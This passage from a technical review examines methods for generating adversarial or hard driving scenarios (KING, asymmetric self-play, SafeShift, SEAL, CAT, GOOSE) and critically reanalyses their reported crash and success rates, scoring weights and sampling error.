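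The fall in collision rate from 100 to 28.6 per cent on KING's own scenes greatly overstates the benefit. The rate starts at 100 per cent only because Hanselmann and colleagues kept scenes in which the original planner had crashed. Unlike CAT's attacks, KING's also stay fixed after fine-tuning, so luck may account for some of the fall. Fine-tuning on ordinary data alone cut the rate by 43 percentage points but made the planner no safer at the junctions.

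Compared with the planner fine-tuned on ordinary data, which is a better baseline, the crash rate fell by 28.6 percentage points on KING scenes and 11.4 points on the hand-written ones. The relative reduction was at least as large on the hand-written scenes, at 58 per cent against 50 per cent on KING scenes. The numbers are small, since 11.4 points on 82 routes is about nine crashes. The planner still completed 94.4 per cent of the route on average, against 95.7 per cent for the baseline, so it did not avoid crashes by stopping.

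This is better evidence of transfer than ARC provides, because a human designed the hazards and the KING attacks came from four other towns. The two sources still overlap. KING also produces crossing collisions at junctions, and both tests use the same simulator and give the planner the exact positions of other vehicles.

### Asymmetric self-play: a separate set of scripted emergencies

KING removes attacks that no driver could survive only after making them. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, instead trained the attacker to avoid them. Their method has two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher earns reward for creating situations in which the student crashes but the teacher, driving the student's car, does not. Its reward is

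$$R_T = C(\pi_{TS},S) - C(\pi_T,N) + \beta\left[I(\pi_{TS}) + I(\pi_T)\right]$$

The first term counts crashes among the student's cars when the teacher controls the rest of the traffic. The second counts crashes among all cars when the teacher controls everything. *I* measures how closely each drive resembles recorded human driving, and β is its weight. The student earns reward for avoiding crashes and driving realistically.

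For example, suppose a teacher's car cuts in and the student hits it. If the teacher brakes in time when it takes the student's place, the first two terms give 1 − 0 = 1. If the teacher also crashes, the second collision involves two cars and the terms give 1 − 2 = −1. An impossible attack therefore earns less than no attack. To stop the teacher from making the attack easier to avoid when it takes the student's place, the training procedure repeats the attacking cars' exact actions in the second drive.

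Zhang, Biswas and colleagues trained on more than 1,000 recordings of highway traffic. They tested on held-out recordings and on a separate set called Safety, which has over 100 highway scenarios that people designed and scripted. These include aggressive cut-ins, hard braking by the car in front and vehicles stopped on the shoulder. None of the policies in the table below trained on this set.

| Training | Collision rate, scripted emergencies | Collision rate, recorded highway traffic |
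|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.41% | 1.88% |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.69% | 0.37% |
| Ordinary self-play | 13.65% | 0.99% |
| KING attacks | 12.65% | 1.42% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.16% | 0.00% |

The policy trained on KING attacks also had the collision penalty, so the effect of the attacks should be measured against a policy with the penalty and no attacks, rather than against plain imitation. Compared with that policy, KING reduced crashes on the scripted emergencies by 14.0 points and asymmetric self-play reduced them by 18.5. The 4.5-point difference is suggestive at best. The supplement to *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* reports a standard deviation of 2.8 points for KING over three training runs, and the KING result comes from the rival team's adaptation of the method.

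A second experiment showed a larger difference. The researchers used the finished teacher to make training data for two complete driving systems that perceive the road through simulated laser scans. One system tracks separate objects and the other estimates which areas will be occupied. After training on ordinary highway data, the first collided in 58.3 per cent of the scripted emergencies and the second in 52.3 per cent. With KING's data, the rates were 6.2 and 50.9 per cent, and with the teacher's data neither system collided.

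The trade-off for the occupancy-based system was much slower driving. In ordinary highway traffic, it covered 35 per cent less distance than the same system trained on ordinary data. The object-based system covered only about 3 per cent less, so its result is more convincing.

People wrote the scripted emergencies as a separate set, so they are further from the training source than ARC's new adversaries. They are about as far from it as KING's junction scenes, and more clearly dangerous. But they take place on highways, as the training does, and a teacher rewarded for causing crashes would probably learn to produce cut-ins and hard braking on its own. Because the emergencies are scripted, the result also doesn't show how the policies would handle a recorded near miss.

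### What a low crash rate can hide

Deliberately weakened versions of the method had the lowest crash rates on the scripted emergencies. When Zhang, Biswas and colleagues stopped requiring the teacher to solve its own problems, the student's collision rate there fell from 8.78 per cent to 2.14 per cent. (The full method scored slightly differently in this comparison than in the main one.) In ordinary highway traffic, the same student's collision rate rose from zero to 1.75 per cent, and it made unnecessary extreme evasive manoeuvres. A test made up only of emergencies would have ranked this overcautious driver first, as with the ARC policy that stayed half a kilometre back. Using hazards from another source does not fix this problem, so such a test needs to be paired with one in ordinary traffic.

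Later evidence for training on solvable attacks is positive but modest. Mei and colleagues also tested their solvable attacks without their method for choosing training scenes. Compared with plain CAT, training on these attacks lowered the crash rate by 2.5 points in adversarial scenes and 1.2 points in normal ones, though the difference in normal scenes is within the variation between runs. Route completion rose by about two points in both, which fits the idea that training on impossible attacks makes a policy timid.

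Ordinary self-play, which nearly matched KING on the scripted emergencies, has since grown much stronger. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving, without an adversary. On 10,000 held-out Waymo scenes, the collision rate was 1.0 per cent in traffic made up of copies of the policy and 2.7 per cent among replayed human drivers. The policy was at fault in most of its collisions among human drivers (2.1 per cent of scenes).

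Cornelisse and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from a model of human driving built from only 30 minutes of data. At-fault collisions among replayed humans fell to 0.7 per cent, but the share of scenes in which the policy left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The share of drives that reached the goal without a collision or a road departure stayed at about 97 per cent. The researchers drew these scenes at random, so most are probably uneventful, and the low rates are little evidence of how the policies would cope in an emergency.

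## SafeShift: finding safety-relevant scenarios in ordinary driving records

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so researchers who want real dangerous scenes rather than scripted ones can search a large set of recordings for them and leave them unaltered. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) did this in *SafeShift* with about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The hardest dangers to find are those that someone avoided by acting early, because nothing happens in the recording.

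### Scoring the recording

SafeShift computes one group of measures for each road user individually. These include speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the difference from the speed limit, time spent waiting to move on and the share of time spent following a lane. An anomaly measure increases with the distance between the road user's path and the nearest cluster of typical movements.

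Another group describes pairs of road users, and includes TTC and time headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed). The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the braking a driver needs, which Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein (2022), in *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets*, write as

$$\text{DRAC}=\frac{(v_2-v_1)^2}{2\,\Delta x}$$

where the *v*s are the two speeds and Δ*x* is the gap. A car closing at 10 metres per second with 25 metres left needs to brake at 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle. With 5 metres left it needs 10, about the limit on a dry road. For crossing paths, SafeShift compares the times at which the two road users would reach the crossing point. It also records collisions and has an anomaly measure for pairs.

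High speed is dangerous but a high TTC is safe, so SafeShift replaces each measure of the TTC kind with 1 divided by its value. A TTC of 2 seconds becomes 0.5, and one of half a second becomes 2. It then keeps the highest value that each measure reaches during the scene, so that eight calm seconds do not dilute a brief near miss. The individual score *I* and the pair score *P* are weighted sums of these peaks:

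$$I_i=\sum_{k} w_k\,\max_t v_{k,t}^{(i)}\qquad\qquad P_{ij}=\sum_{m} u_m\,\max_t v_{m,t}^{(i,j)}$$

Here *v* is the value of a measure at time *t*, and *w* and *u* are fixed weights. A road user's trajectory score adds its individual score to its pair scores with everyone else, and the scene score combines the trajectory scores:

$$T_i=I_i+\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,T_i$$

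The weight *a* is larger for road users who come close to one that Waymo marked for prediction. Dividing by *N*, the number of road users, is meant to keep scenes from scoring highly just because they are crowded.

### Scoring what could have happened

To find the drivers who acted early, Stoler and colleagues ask what would have happened if they had not. They take one road user's first second of movement, extend it along its lane at constant speed, as if the driver were distracted, and leave everyone else as recorded. Road users without a lane, such as many pedestrians, continue in a straight line. SafeShift scores the extended path in the same way and keeps the larger result:

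$$T_i^{*}=\max\left(T_i^{\text{recorded}},\;T_i^{\text{extended}}\right)$$

In an invented example, cars A and B are both travelling at 15 metres per second, with A 30 metres behind B, when a traffic light ahead turns red. B brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops after five seconds. A's driver also sees the light and starts braking at the same moment, at 2.5 metres per second squared, and stops 22.5 metres behind B. If A had kept its speed, it would have hit B after about four and a half seconds.

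The table gives the peak value of each of four pair measures, with every weight set to 1. For the extended path, the values come from the last 0.1-second step before contact, when 0.96 metres remain.

| Measure | As recorded | Only A extended | Both cars extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / time headway | 1 / 2.0 s = 0.50 | 1 / 0.064 s = 15.6 | 1 / 2.0 s = 0.50 |
| 1 / TTC | 1 / 9.5 s = 0.11 | 1 / 0.0727 s = 13.8 | 0 (gap not closing) |
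| Braking needed (m/s²) | 0.13 | 90.8 | 0 |
| Collision | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair score | 0.74 | 121 | 0.50 |

The recording looks harmless, but the extension raises the pair score from below 1 to 121. The last column shows why SafeShift extends only one path at a time. If B also continues through the red light, the gap never closes, so the danger disappears.

The example is also an everyday stop at a traffic light, which shows a weakness of the method. Much of ordinary driving is safe only because people react. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that builds on SafeShift's scoring, applied a similar constant-speed extension to 5,000 scenes from each of three datasets. At least 70 per cent of the Waymo scenes contained a road user whose failure to react would have raised the danger score by more than a set threshold. Checking whether a crash was possible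 therefore rules out few scenes, and the ranking depends on how large the score becomes.

### What happened to the prediction models

Stoler and colleagues held out the 20 per cent of scenes with the highest scores, about 35,000, and trained two trajectory-prediction models, MTR and A-VRNN, on the rest. MTR led Waymo's public ranking at the time, and A-VRNN is simpler. Both models use one second of observed traffic to predict where each road user will go. The collision rate is the average number of other road users that a predicted path hits when the others follow their recorded paths.

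For comparison, the researchers also tried choosing the held-out scenes at random and choosing them with an existing method that groups scenes by features such as lane shape. Each cell below gives two collision rates, first on new scenes like the training scenes and then on the held-out scenes.

| How scenes were held out | MTR | A-VRNN | Recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.057 → 0.058 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
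| By lane shape and location | 0.060 → 0.051 | 0.062 → 0.049 | 0.009 → 0.007 |
| By SafeShift score | 0.044 → 0.100 | 0.042 → 0.099 | 0.005 → 0.017 |

Collision rates were higher on the high-scoring scenes, by 127 per cent for MTR and 136 per cent for A-VRNN. The score clearly identifies scenes in which a wrong prediction is more likely to end in contact. Even the recorded paths overlap more often there, presumably because road users pass so close that small errors in position or size register as contact.

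It is less clear that the models did worse because they had not trained on such scenes. MTR's average position error hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.74 metres, so its predictions were about as accurate as before, but there was more to hit. The random split offers a rough check. If leaving out the dangerous fifth of scenes had damaged MTR, its collision rate over all scenes should be higher than the 0.061 of an MTR trained on a random selection. Its rates were 0.044 on the other four fifths and 0.100 on the dangerous fifth, which gives a weighted average of 0.055, slightly lower than 0.061. (This is approximate because the published rates average over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.) Most of the rise therefore seems to come from sorting hard scenes from easy ones.

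The counterfactual step adds a little to this sorting. When the researchers scored only the recorded paths, MTR's collision rate rose 115 per cent, from 0.041 to 0.088. They do not report repeated training runs, so the difference between 115 and 127 per cent may be partly noise.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) changed the score to measure danger to the ego vehicle alone and found a smaller effect. With the top 15 per cent of about 45,000 Waymo scenes held out, collision rates rose by 26 per cent on average across five prediction models. The rate for a reduced version of MTR rose by 28 per cent. The two studies define the collision rate differently, so the gap between 28 and 127 per cent does not measure the effect of changing the score.

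### The remedy

Stoler and colleagues also tried to make the models safer in three ways. They gave high-scoring road users more weight in training, added each road user's extended-path score as an input, and trained the models to put more confidence in predicted paths that collide with fewer other road users. The collision rate on the held-out scenes fell from 0.100 to 0.086 for MTR and from 0.099 to 0.093 for A-VRNN. These cuts of 14 and 6 per cent average to the 10 per cent that the researchers report.

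The remedy did not help the models more on hard scenes than on ordinary ones. On new scenes like the training scenes, it cut MTR's collision rate by 16 per cent and A-VRNN's by 7 per cent, so the gap between ordinary and hard scenes stayed as wide as before. On their own, the score-based changes raised MTR's collision rate on the held-out scenes by 3 per cent, while collision training without the scores cut it by 7 per cent. The full remedy raised MTR's average position error on those scenes from 0.74 to 0.89 metres, although it lowered A-VRNN's.

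### From prediction to driving

These results do not show how well a driving policy would handle the same scenes. A predictor forecasts all eight seconds of movement after one second of observation, whereas a policy observes the scene again at every step and can brake when a gap starts to close. But a policy's small mistakes can also build up, because each action changes the situation it faces next. A policy could therefore drive well or badly in a scene where predictors have a high collision rate.

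A predicted collision isn't always an error. MTR predicts several possible futures for each road user, and one in which a car fails to yield may be a useful warning to the ego vehicle, even though the collision rate counts the collision as a failure.

The scene score also covers everyone near the road users marked for prediction. A high score may come from a cyclist and a van on the far side of a junction while the ego vehicle waits at a light, and a policy would pass such a test by staying still. In a driving test, the danger needs to involve the ego vehicle. Stoler and colleagues later built such a test in SEAL by choosing scenes according to the trajectory scores of the two interacting vehicles.

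### Unfamiliar roads and difficult segments

Earlier researchers had chosen hard test scenes in other ways. Filos, Tigas and colleagues introduced CARNOVEL, a set of tests in the CARLA simulator, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). Policies learn from demonstrations in one simulated town and then drive on roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles, none of which the town contains.

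Two earlier methods that had succeeded almost every time in another CARLA town reached their goal in only 8 and 20 per cent of the roundabout drives. The researchers' method trains several imitation models, has each one rate the possible plans, and chooses the plan whose lowest rating is highest. It succeeded in 42 per cent of roundabout drives, 87 per cent of those with odd turns and 88 per cent of those with hills.

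CARNOVEL is out-of-distribution for these policies, but it selects mainly for unfamiliar roads rather than danger, so even an empty roundabout would qualify. Another part of the benchmark shows that the two kinds of difficulty do not always occur together. One policy that received exact information about its surroundings succeeded in 65 per cent of drives through a busy town, but in no more than 5 per cent of those with roundabouts, hills or odd turns. Navarro and colleagues found a similar pattern in recorded traffic. When they held out scenes with unusual road layouts, the error in the predicted final position rose by 13 per cent on average, while collision rates fell by 5 per cent.

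*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested driving policies on scenarios selected for danger. The researchers cut recordings from Waymo vehicles in San Francisco into ten-second segments. People labelled about 86,000 segments by whether Waymo's own planner had a collision or near miss when it drove them again in simulation, and 5,600 had one. A classifier trained on these labels then ranked four million other segments, and the researchers took the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent.

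They tested policies under log replay and counted a drive as a failure if the ego vehicle hit something or left the road. On the hardest 1 per cent, the failure rates were:

| Training segments | Imitation alone | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Hardest 10% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Hardest 1% | 7.7% | 3.6% |

Training on the hardest tenth worked best for both methods. The combined policy failed less often but made less progress, covering 88 per cent of the human driver's distance on the ordinary test set, compared with 98 per cent for imitation alone.

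The training data in every row includes hard segments. The test segments were new, but as Stoler and colleagues point out, Lu and colleagues did not hold out the hardest scenarios. The experiment therefore shows that training on hard recordings helps with other hard recordings from the same source. SafeShift's split is designed to test a policy on a level of danger absent from its training, which this experiment did not do.

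The difficulty levels also depend on the planner used to produce the labels. The combined policy trained on the hardest tenth failed slightly less often on the hardest 1 per cent than on the ordinary test set (2.6 against 2.8 per cent), so the scenarios that were hard for Waymo's planner were apparently not very hard for this policy.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

SafeShift's score depends on weights that people chose, though not on any planner. It is a weighted sum of speeds, decelerations and inverted times, which have different units, so the weights determine how much each quantity counts. With every weight at 1, driving 15 metres per second faster on an empty motorway would add as much to the score as a time headway of 0.067 seconds. With different weights, different scenes would be held out, and a policy's measured robustness could change.

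Stoler and colleagues criticise earlier scoring systems for relying on hand-set weights and thresholds. They removed the thresholds but took their weights from Glasmacher and colleagues, who had designed them for a different purpose, comparing datasets recorded from above at fixed sites. The Glasmacher framework covers all interesting situations, including behaviour that is merely unusual. Glasmacher and colleagues checked its scores against experts' perceptions in a survey, which is a reasonable test of interest but not of crash risk. The framework also excludes normal driving by design. At city speeds, for example, it registers acceleration or braking along the road only above 4 metres per second squared.

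Without thresholds or caps, a single measure can dominate the score. In the traffic-light example, the braking term contributes 91 of the 121 points, because DRAC grows without limit as the gap closes. A car cannot brake at 91 metres per second squared, so above about 10, a higher value no longer means that a crash is harder to avoid. Some measures also suit only certain situations. Glasmacher and colleagues rate time headway as very good for following traffic but poor for merging, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* recommends judging whether a measure suits the task.

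The best evidence for the weights is limited. The selected scenes were harder for both models, and MTR's collision rate rose sharply with each of the five versions of the score that Stoler and colleagues tried. But all five versions used the same weights, and the researchers did not report results with others. A score built largely from closeness and collisions will also naturally find scenes where predicted paths collide. The project's code page, cmubig's *SafeShift*, offers the finished splits for download but no instructions for computing the scores, so anyone who uses the splits also adopts the weights.

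The 2026 toolkit addresses part of the objection. Navarro and colleagues recalibrate the weights and thresholds to each measure's distribution in a given dataset, and cap DRAC at 20 metres per second squared. The cap alone would lower the score in the traffic-light example from 121 to about 50, with no single measure supplying more than half. The toolkit also adds a multiplier for interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, which is sensible but still a judgement about whose danger matters most. A drawback of recalibration is that the same near miss can now score differently in two datasets.

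The rule for combining scores matters as well as the weights. *ControlledShifts* includes a test set made up of the 15 per cent of scenes with the most road users who do not affect the ego vehicle. This set and the ego-centred danger set share only 1 per cent of their combined scenes, whereas two unrelated selections of that size would share about 8 per cent. A likely reason is that the danger score is divided by the number of road users, so many harmless ones would lower the score of a scene with one dangerous encounter. The danger set could then leave out a near miss on a busy street but include a milder one on a quiet road.

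## SEAL: testing on three generators and two sets of real scenarios

A year after SafeShift, the same group, Stoler and colleagues, used SafeShift's scores to choose hard recordings for a test of driving policies. They trained policies in four ways and tested them on attacks from three generators and on two sets of unaltered recordings. Training against CAT prevented about 30 per cent of crashes on every generator's attacks, but none on the hard recordings. Training against SEAL, the group's own generator, prevented about a quarter of the crashes on the hard recordings. Both results come from 100 scenes and four training runs, and later figures from the same group make them look less certain.

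### How SEAL chooses a path

SEAL (Skill-Enabled Adversary Learning) begins with the same 32 candidate paths as CAT. Stoler and colleagues object that CAT's search for collisions overlooks attacks that force the ego vehicle to brake hard or swerve without being hit. SEAL therefore adds two scores, one for closeness and one for a forced change of course:

$$f_{\text{close}}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{8}\min_t d_t\right)\qquad f_{\text{change}}=1-\exp\left(-\frac{1}{8}\sum_t m_t\right)$$

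Here *d* is the distance in metres between the two vehicles at time step *t*, and *m* is the distance between the ego vehicle's positions at that step in two successive drives. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The 8 is a setting that controls how quickly the scores change with distance.

An adversary that comes within 2 metres scores 0.78 for closeness, and one that stays 16 metres away scores 0.14. The measure is crude at short range. If *d* is measured between the vehicles' centres, two 4.5-metre cars touching nose to tail score 0.57, while a car passing harmlessly 3.5 metres to the side scores 0.65. The second score helps here, because a harmless pass leaves the ego vehicle's course unchanged. But even small shifts in course score highly. Over the 80 steps of an eight-second drive, an average shift of 10 centimetres adds up to 8 metres and scores 0.63, and an average shift of half a metre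 scores 0.99. As published, the formula barely distinguishes slight braking from an emergency swerve, so SEAL in effect looks for close encounters in which the ego vehicle reacts at all.

SEAL has to predict both scores because the drive they describe has not happened yet. It uses a neural network trained on simulated encounters in which the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) drove the ego vehicle. The network takes one earlier drive and one candidate path and estimates the sum of the two scores. SEAL averages these estimates over the policy's last five drives and picks the candidate with the highest average. This avoids simulating every candidate, but the network learned how IDM reacts, and a half-trained policy may react quite differently.

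### An adversary that reacts

SEAL's adversary, unlike CAT's, follows its chosen path only at first. At a fixed point before the expected moment of greatest danger, a second program takes over. It observes the ego vehicle and can respond to it, using the chosen path only as a series of waypoints 8 metres apart.

SEAL's adversary drives using skills, which are one-second sequences of steering and acceleration. The researchers collected these by running simulated traffic with IDM controlling every vehicle and cutting the drives into segments. They labelled segments from the last two seconds before a collision as adversarial, and discarded those from the last two seconds before a vehicle left the road. One neural network compresses each segment into a short code from which it can rebuild the actions. Two more networks learn which codes suit a given situation, one from the adversarial segments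 and one from the benign segments. The adversary uses the network trained on adversarial segments, which tends to produce moves such as cutting off another car or braking sharply in front of it.

The skills are only partly human-like. Stoler and colleagues use that term because, in their view, people also drive by choosing manoeuvres rather than individual pedal movements. But SEAL's manoeuvres come from a rule-based simulation, so they don't include real drivers' misjudgements.

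The researchers also trained policies against partial versions of SEAL. One kept CAT's selection rule, another used benign skills, and a third sent the adversary along a fixed path. SEAL with both CAT's rule and a fixed path is the same as CAT. The full version produced the best policies on all five test sets.

### GOOSE

Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues (2024) designed the third generator, *GOOSE*, to test lane-keeping systems, not to train driving policies. GOOSE describes the adversary's path as a smooth curve with five control points. A reinforcement-learning agent moves the points and changes how strongly each one pulls on the curve. At each step, the agent adjusts the curve, runs a whole simulation and observes how the ego vehicle responded. It receives a penalty of one for every attempt until the scene meets a stated goal, such as reaching a certain distance between the vehicles while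 keeping the adversary's acceleration and steering within limits. The original tasks were braking in front of the ego vehicle, cutting in and cutting out.

Stoler and colleagues trained GOOSE on their own base scenes with the braking task and gave it five attempts per scene, to match the other generators. This new setup may have weakened its attacks. GOOSE was also a weak attacker in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, where a trained policy crashed in 13.9 per cent of GOOSE's scenes, compared with 16.8 per cent in unaltered traffic. The same policy crashed in 37.6 per cent of SEAL's scenes and 36.8 per cent of CAT's. The two GOOSE implementations must differ a good deal, because in Stoler and colleagues' test GOOSE's attacks raised the crash rate of policies trained without attacks from 21 to 37 per cent.

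### The five test sets

Each generator altered the 100 held-out base scenes, which gave three sets of attacks. The unaltered scenes made a fourth set. The generators attacked each finished policy for five rounds, and only the last round counted. This attack is more persistent than the single attempt in CAT's original test.

The fifth set contains 100 hard recordings. The researchers drew them at random from scenes in which Waymo had labelled two interacting road users and the two had SafeShift trajectory scores in the top fifth of the dataset. The policy replaces whichever of the two scored higher. Some of that score may reflect the recorded driver's own speed or braking, and this part of the danger disappears when the policy takes over.

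One group of policies trained on unaltered recordings, and the other three groups each trained against GOOSE, CAT or SEAL. All four used the same learning method, which *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. The policy starts with ready-made skills learned from a rule-based driver, much like SEAL's adversary, and reinforcement learning adds corrections to them. The researchers trained each group four times and reported the median.

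### Fewer crashes, except on the hard recordings

Crash rates in per cent were:

| Test set | Trained without attacks | Trained on GOOSE | Trained on CAT | Trained on SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE attacks | 37 | 35 | 27 | 27 |
| CAT attacks | 46 | 47 | 32 | 32 |
| SEAL attacks | 50 | 46 | 34 | 36 |
| Ordinary recordings | 21 | 23 | 15 | 15 |
| Hard recordings | 38 | 42 | 38 | 29 |

CAT training cut the crash rate on CAT's own attacks by 14 points, from 46 to 32 per cent. On SEAL's attacks it cut the rate by 16 points, which gives no sign that testing on CAT's own attacks had overstated the benefit. CAT training prevented between 27 and 32 per cent of crashes on all three sets of attacks and on ordinary recordings, but it did not reduce crashes on the hard recordings.

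SEAL training prevented 27 to 30 per cent of crashes on the first four sets and 24 per cent on the hard recordings, where the crash rate fell from 38 to 29 per cent.

The first four sets use the same 100 base scenes, with the same roads and surrounding traffic, while the hard recordings come from other places. CAT-trained policies may therefore have failed on the hard recordings because the kind of hazard was new or because the roads and traffic were new. Testing the policies on CAT attacks added to the hard base scenes would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include such a test.

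### Crashes traded for road departures

CAT looks less good on success rate. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with the share of drives that left the road in brackets. The researchers took the median of each rate separately, so the rates for the three endings do not always add up to 100.

| Test set | Trained without attacks | Trained on GOOSE | Trained on CAT | Trained on SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
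| GOOSE attacks | 41 (23) | 37 (30) | 35 (39) | 44 (27) |
| CAT attacks | 32 (22) | 25 (31) | 32 (40) | 42 (24) |
| SEAL attacks | 33 (21) | 26 (27) | 31 (36) | 38 (25) |
| Ordinary recordings | 48 (28) | 44 (34) | 50 (36) | 59 (27) |
| Hard recordings | 28 (33) | 19 (36) | 24 (37) | 38 (33) |

Even against CAT's own attacks, the policy reached its goal in 32 per cent of drives with or without CAT training, because crashes fell but road departures rose from 22 to 40 per cent.

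In some of these departures, the policy may have dodged the adversary successfully but crossed a line on the road. Others may have nothing to do with the adversary. A drive ends at the first failure, so a policy that steers badly may leave the road before the attack happens, which lowers its crash rate without any gain in skill. A rough correction is to count only drives that did not end off the road. In those drives, CAT's attacks caused crashes 59 per cent of the time for policies trained without attacks and 50 per cent for CAT-trained policies. With this correction, the share of crashes prevented drops from 30 to 15 per cent.

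Zhang and colleagues had found that CAT training increased route completion on CAT's attacks, so the trade-off may depend on the learning method. On the three sets of attacks, SEAL-trained policies also left the road more often than policies trained without attacks, but by at most four points.

On the hard recordings, only SEAL-trained policies succeeded more often than policies trained without attacks, which succeeded 28 per cent of the time. CAT-trained policies succeeded 24 per cent of the time and GOOSE-trained policies 19 per cent. GOOSE-trained policies also succeeded less often than policies trained without attacks on every other set.

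### The average gain of 21.5 per cent

Stoler and colleagues report that SEAL training raised success by 21.5 per cent on average over the best of the other three methods. In the table, SEAL led the best rival by 3 percentage points on GOOSE's attacks, 10 on CAT's, 5 on its own, 9 on ordinary recordings and 10 on hard ones. As percentages of the rival's success rate, these leads are 7, 31, 15, 18 and 36, which average about 21.5.

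The average lead is only 7.4 percentage points. The relative lead looks larger because every policy had a low success rate. On the hard recordings, SEAL-trained policies still failed in 62 scenes out of 100. Without SEAL's own attacks, the average relative lead would rise to 23 per cent, so including them does not inflate it.

### Sampling error

If a policy crashes in a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen scenes, the standard error of its crash rate is

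$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.38\times0.62}{100}}\approx0.049$$

A rate of 38 per cent on 100 scenes has a standard error of about five points, so the true rate will quite often differ from it by more than that. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about seven points if the two are independent. CAT's measured crash reduction of zero on the hard recordings is therefore compatible with a true reduction or increase of ten points.

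The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because all the policies drove the same scenes. If two policies had different outcomes in only 30 of the 100 scenes, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points. Averaging over training runs also reduces the uncertainty a little, but it can't correct for an unlucky choice of scenes, because all the runs share them. SEAL's 9-point crash reduction on the hard recordings is between one and two standard errors, which is suggestive but weak evidence. Its lead on all five sets adds less support than it seems to, because four of the sets share base scenes and the same policies drove all five.

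Luck in training adds a further source of error. In *RCG*, Stoler and colleagues published the same comparison again, this time with the mean and standard deviation over four runs. Their own new method is the main subject there, and SEAL appears as one of the baselines. Success rates in per cent were:

| Test set and source | Trained without attacks | Trained on CAT | Trained on SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
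| CAT attacks, first paper (median) | 32 | 32 | 42 |
| CAT attacks, *RCG* (mean, standard deviation) | 31.5 (1.8) | 33.0 (6.3) | 34.0 (3.2) |
| Hard recordings, first paper (median) | 28 | 24 | 38 |
| Hard recordings, *RCG* (mean, standard deviation) | 29.0 (4.9) | 29.5 (10.7) | 36.5 (10.2) |

CAT is no longer at a disadvantage on the hard recordings, possibly because of a single run. Success in 22, 24, 24 and 48 scenes, for example, would give the median of 24, the mean of 29.5 and the large standard deviation, because one very good run raises the mean much more than the median. Four runs are too few to tell whether such a run was a fluke or whether CAT training works well about a quarter of the time.

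SEAL's lead on CAT's attacks has shrunk from ten points to one. A different way of averaging cannot explain this change, because four runs with a median of 42 and a mean of 34 would have a far larger standard deviation than 3.2. The SEAL figures must come from new runs or a changed set-up. Stoler and colleagues give yet another figure on their project page, an average success rate of 40 per cent for SEAL-trained policies, whereas the five medians in the table of success rates average 44 per cent. The page and the table agree for CAT and GOOSE.

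With the *RCG* figures, SEAL's average gain over the best of the other three methods falls from 21.5 to about 8 per cent, and on GOOSE's attacks the policy trained without attacks is slightly ahead. SEAL's lead on the hard recordings holds up best, at 7 points over CAT and 7.5 over the policy trained without attacks, though random variation between training runs alone gives the latter comparison a standard error of about 6 points. Other groups would have trouble settling the matter by running the original code, because Stoler and colleagues have not yet put instructions on their code page, though they promise to add them soon.

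There is better evidence that fewer crashes come with more road departures. Averaged over seven test sets in *RCG*, CAT training cut the crash rate from 39.0 to 28.5 per cent but raised the road departure rate from 24.9 to 34.7 per cent. The success rate rose by less than one percentage point. SEAL training balanced the two better, with 31.3 per cent crashes and 28.9 per cent road departures. Stoler and colleagues show two failures of SEAL-trained policies in hard recorded scenarios. In one, the policy overreacts to a merging car and hits a different vehicle. In the other, it takes a left turn too wide and leaves the road.

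### Whether the scenes can be solved

A low success rate would mean little if nobody could have driven through the scene. Mei and colleagues define a scenario *s* as solvable if at least one policy gets through it safely:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi,s)\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here *J* is the expected score of policy π in the scenario, Π is the set of all possible policies, and δ is the lowest score that counts as safe. One safe drive by any driver proves that a scenario is solvable, but a failed drive doesn't prove that it is unsolvable, because a better driver might have driven it safely.

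Stoler and colleagues replayed the recorded human driver's path in every test set. The replay succeeded in 97 of the 100 hard recordings, and the three failures presumably come from small errors in rebuilding the scenes. Nearly all the hard recordings are therefore solvable, at least by driving as the human did, so most of the policies' failures there are due to the policies rather than to impossible scenarios.

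Against the attacks, the replayed path succeeded in 59 per cent of GOOSE's scenes, 32 per cent of SEAL's and 18 per cent of CAT's. Many of the attacks it failed may still be survivable, because a replayed path cannot brake or swerve, and the generators had five rounds to aim at a vehicle that moved the same way each time. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that CAT hit the replayed driver in 90 per cent of scenes but a trained policy in 37 per cent. For SEAL the figures were 59 and 38 per cent. SEAL's hit rate falls much less against a vehicle that can respond, as one would expect if its adversary responds too.

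The rule-based expert of Mei and colleagues failed on about 4 per cent of DenseTNT's candidate paths, but this gives only a rough idea of how many attacks are impossible. The expert brakes for any collision it predicts in front or at the side, and accelerates when a car approaches fast from behind and the road ahead is clear. Otherwise it follows its lane and never swerves, so some of the paths it failed on may be solvable. Even so, impossible attacks are probably more common among the dangerous paths that CAT and SEAL select than among the candidates as a whole.

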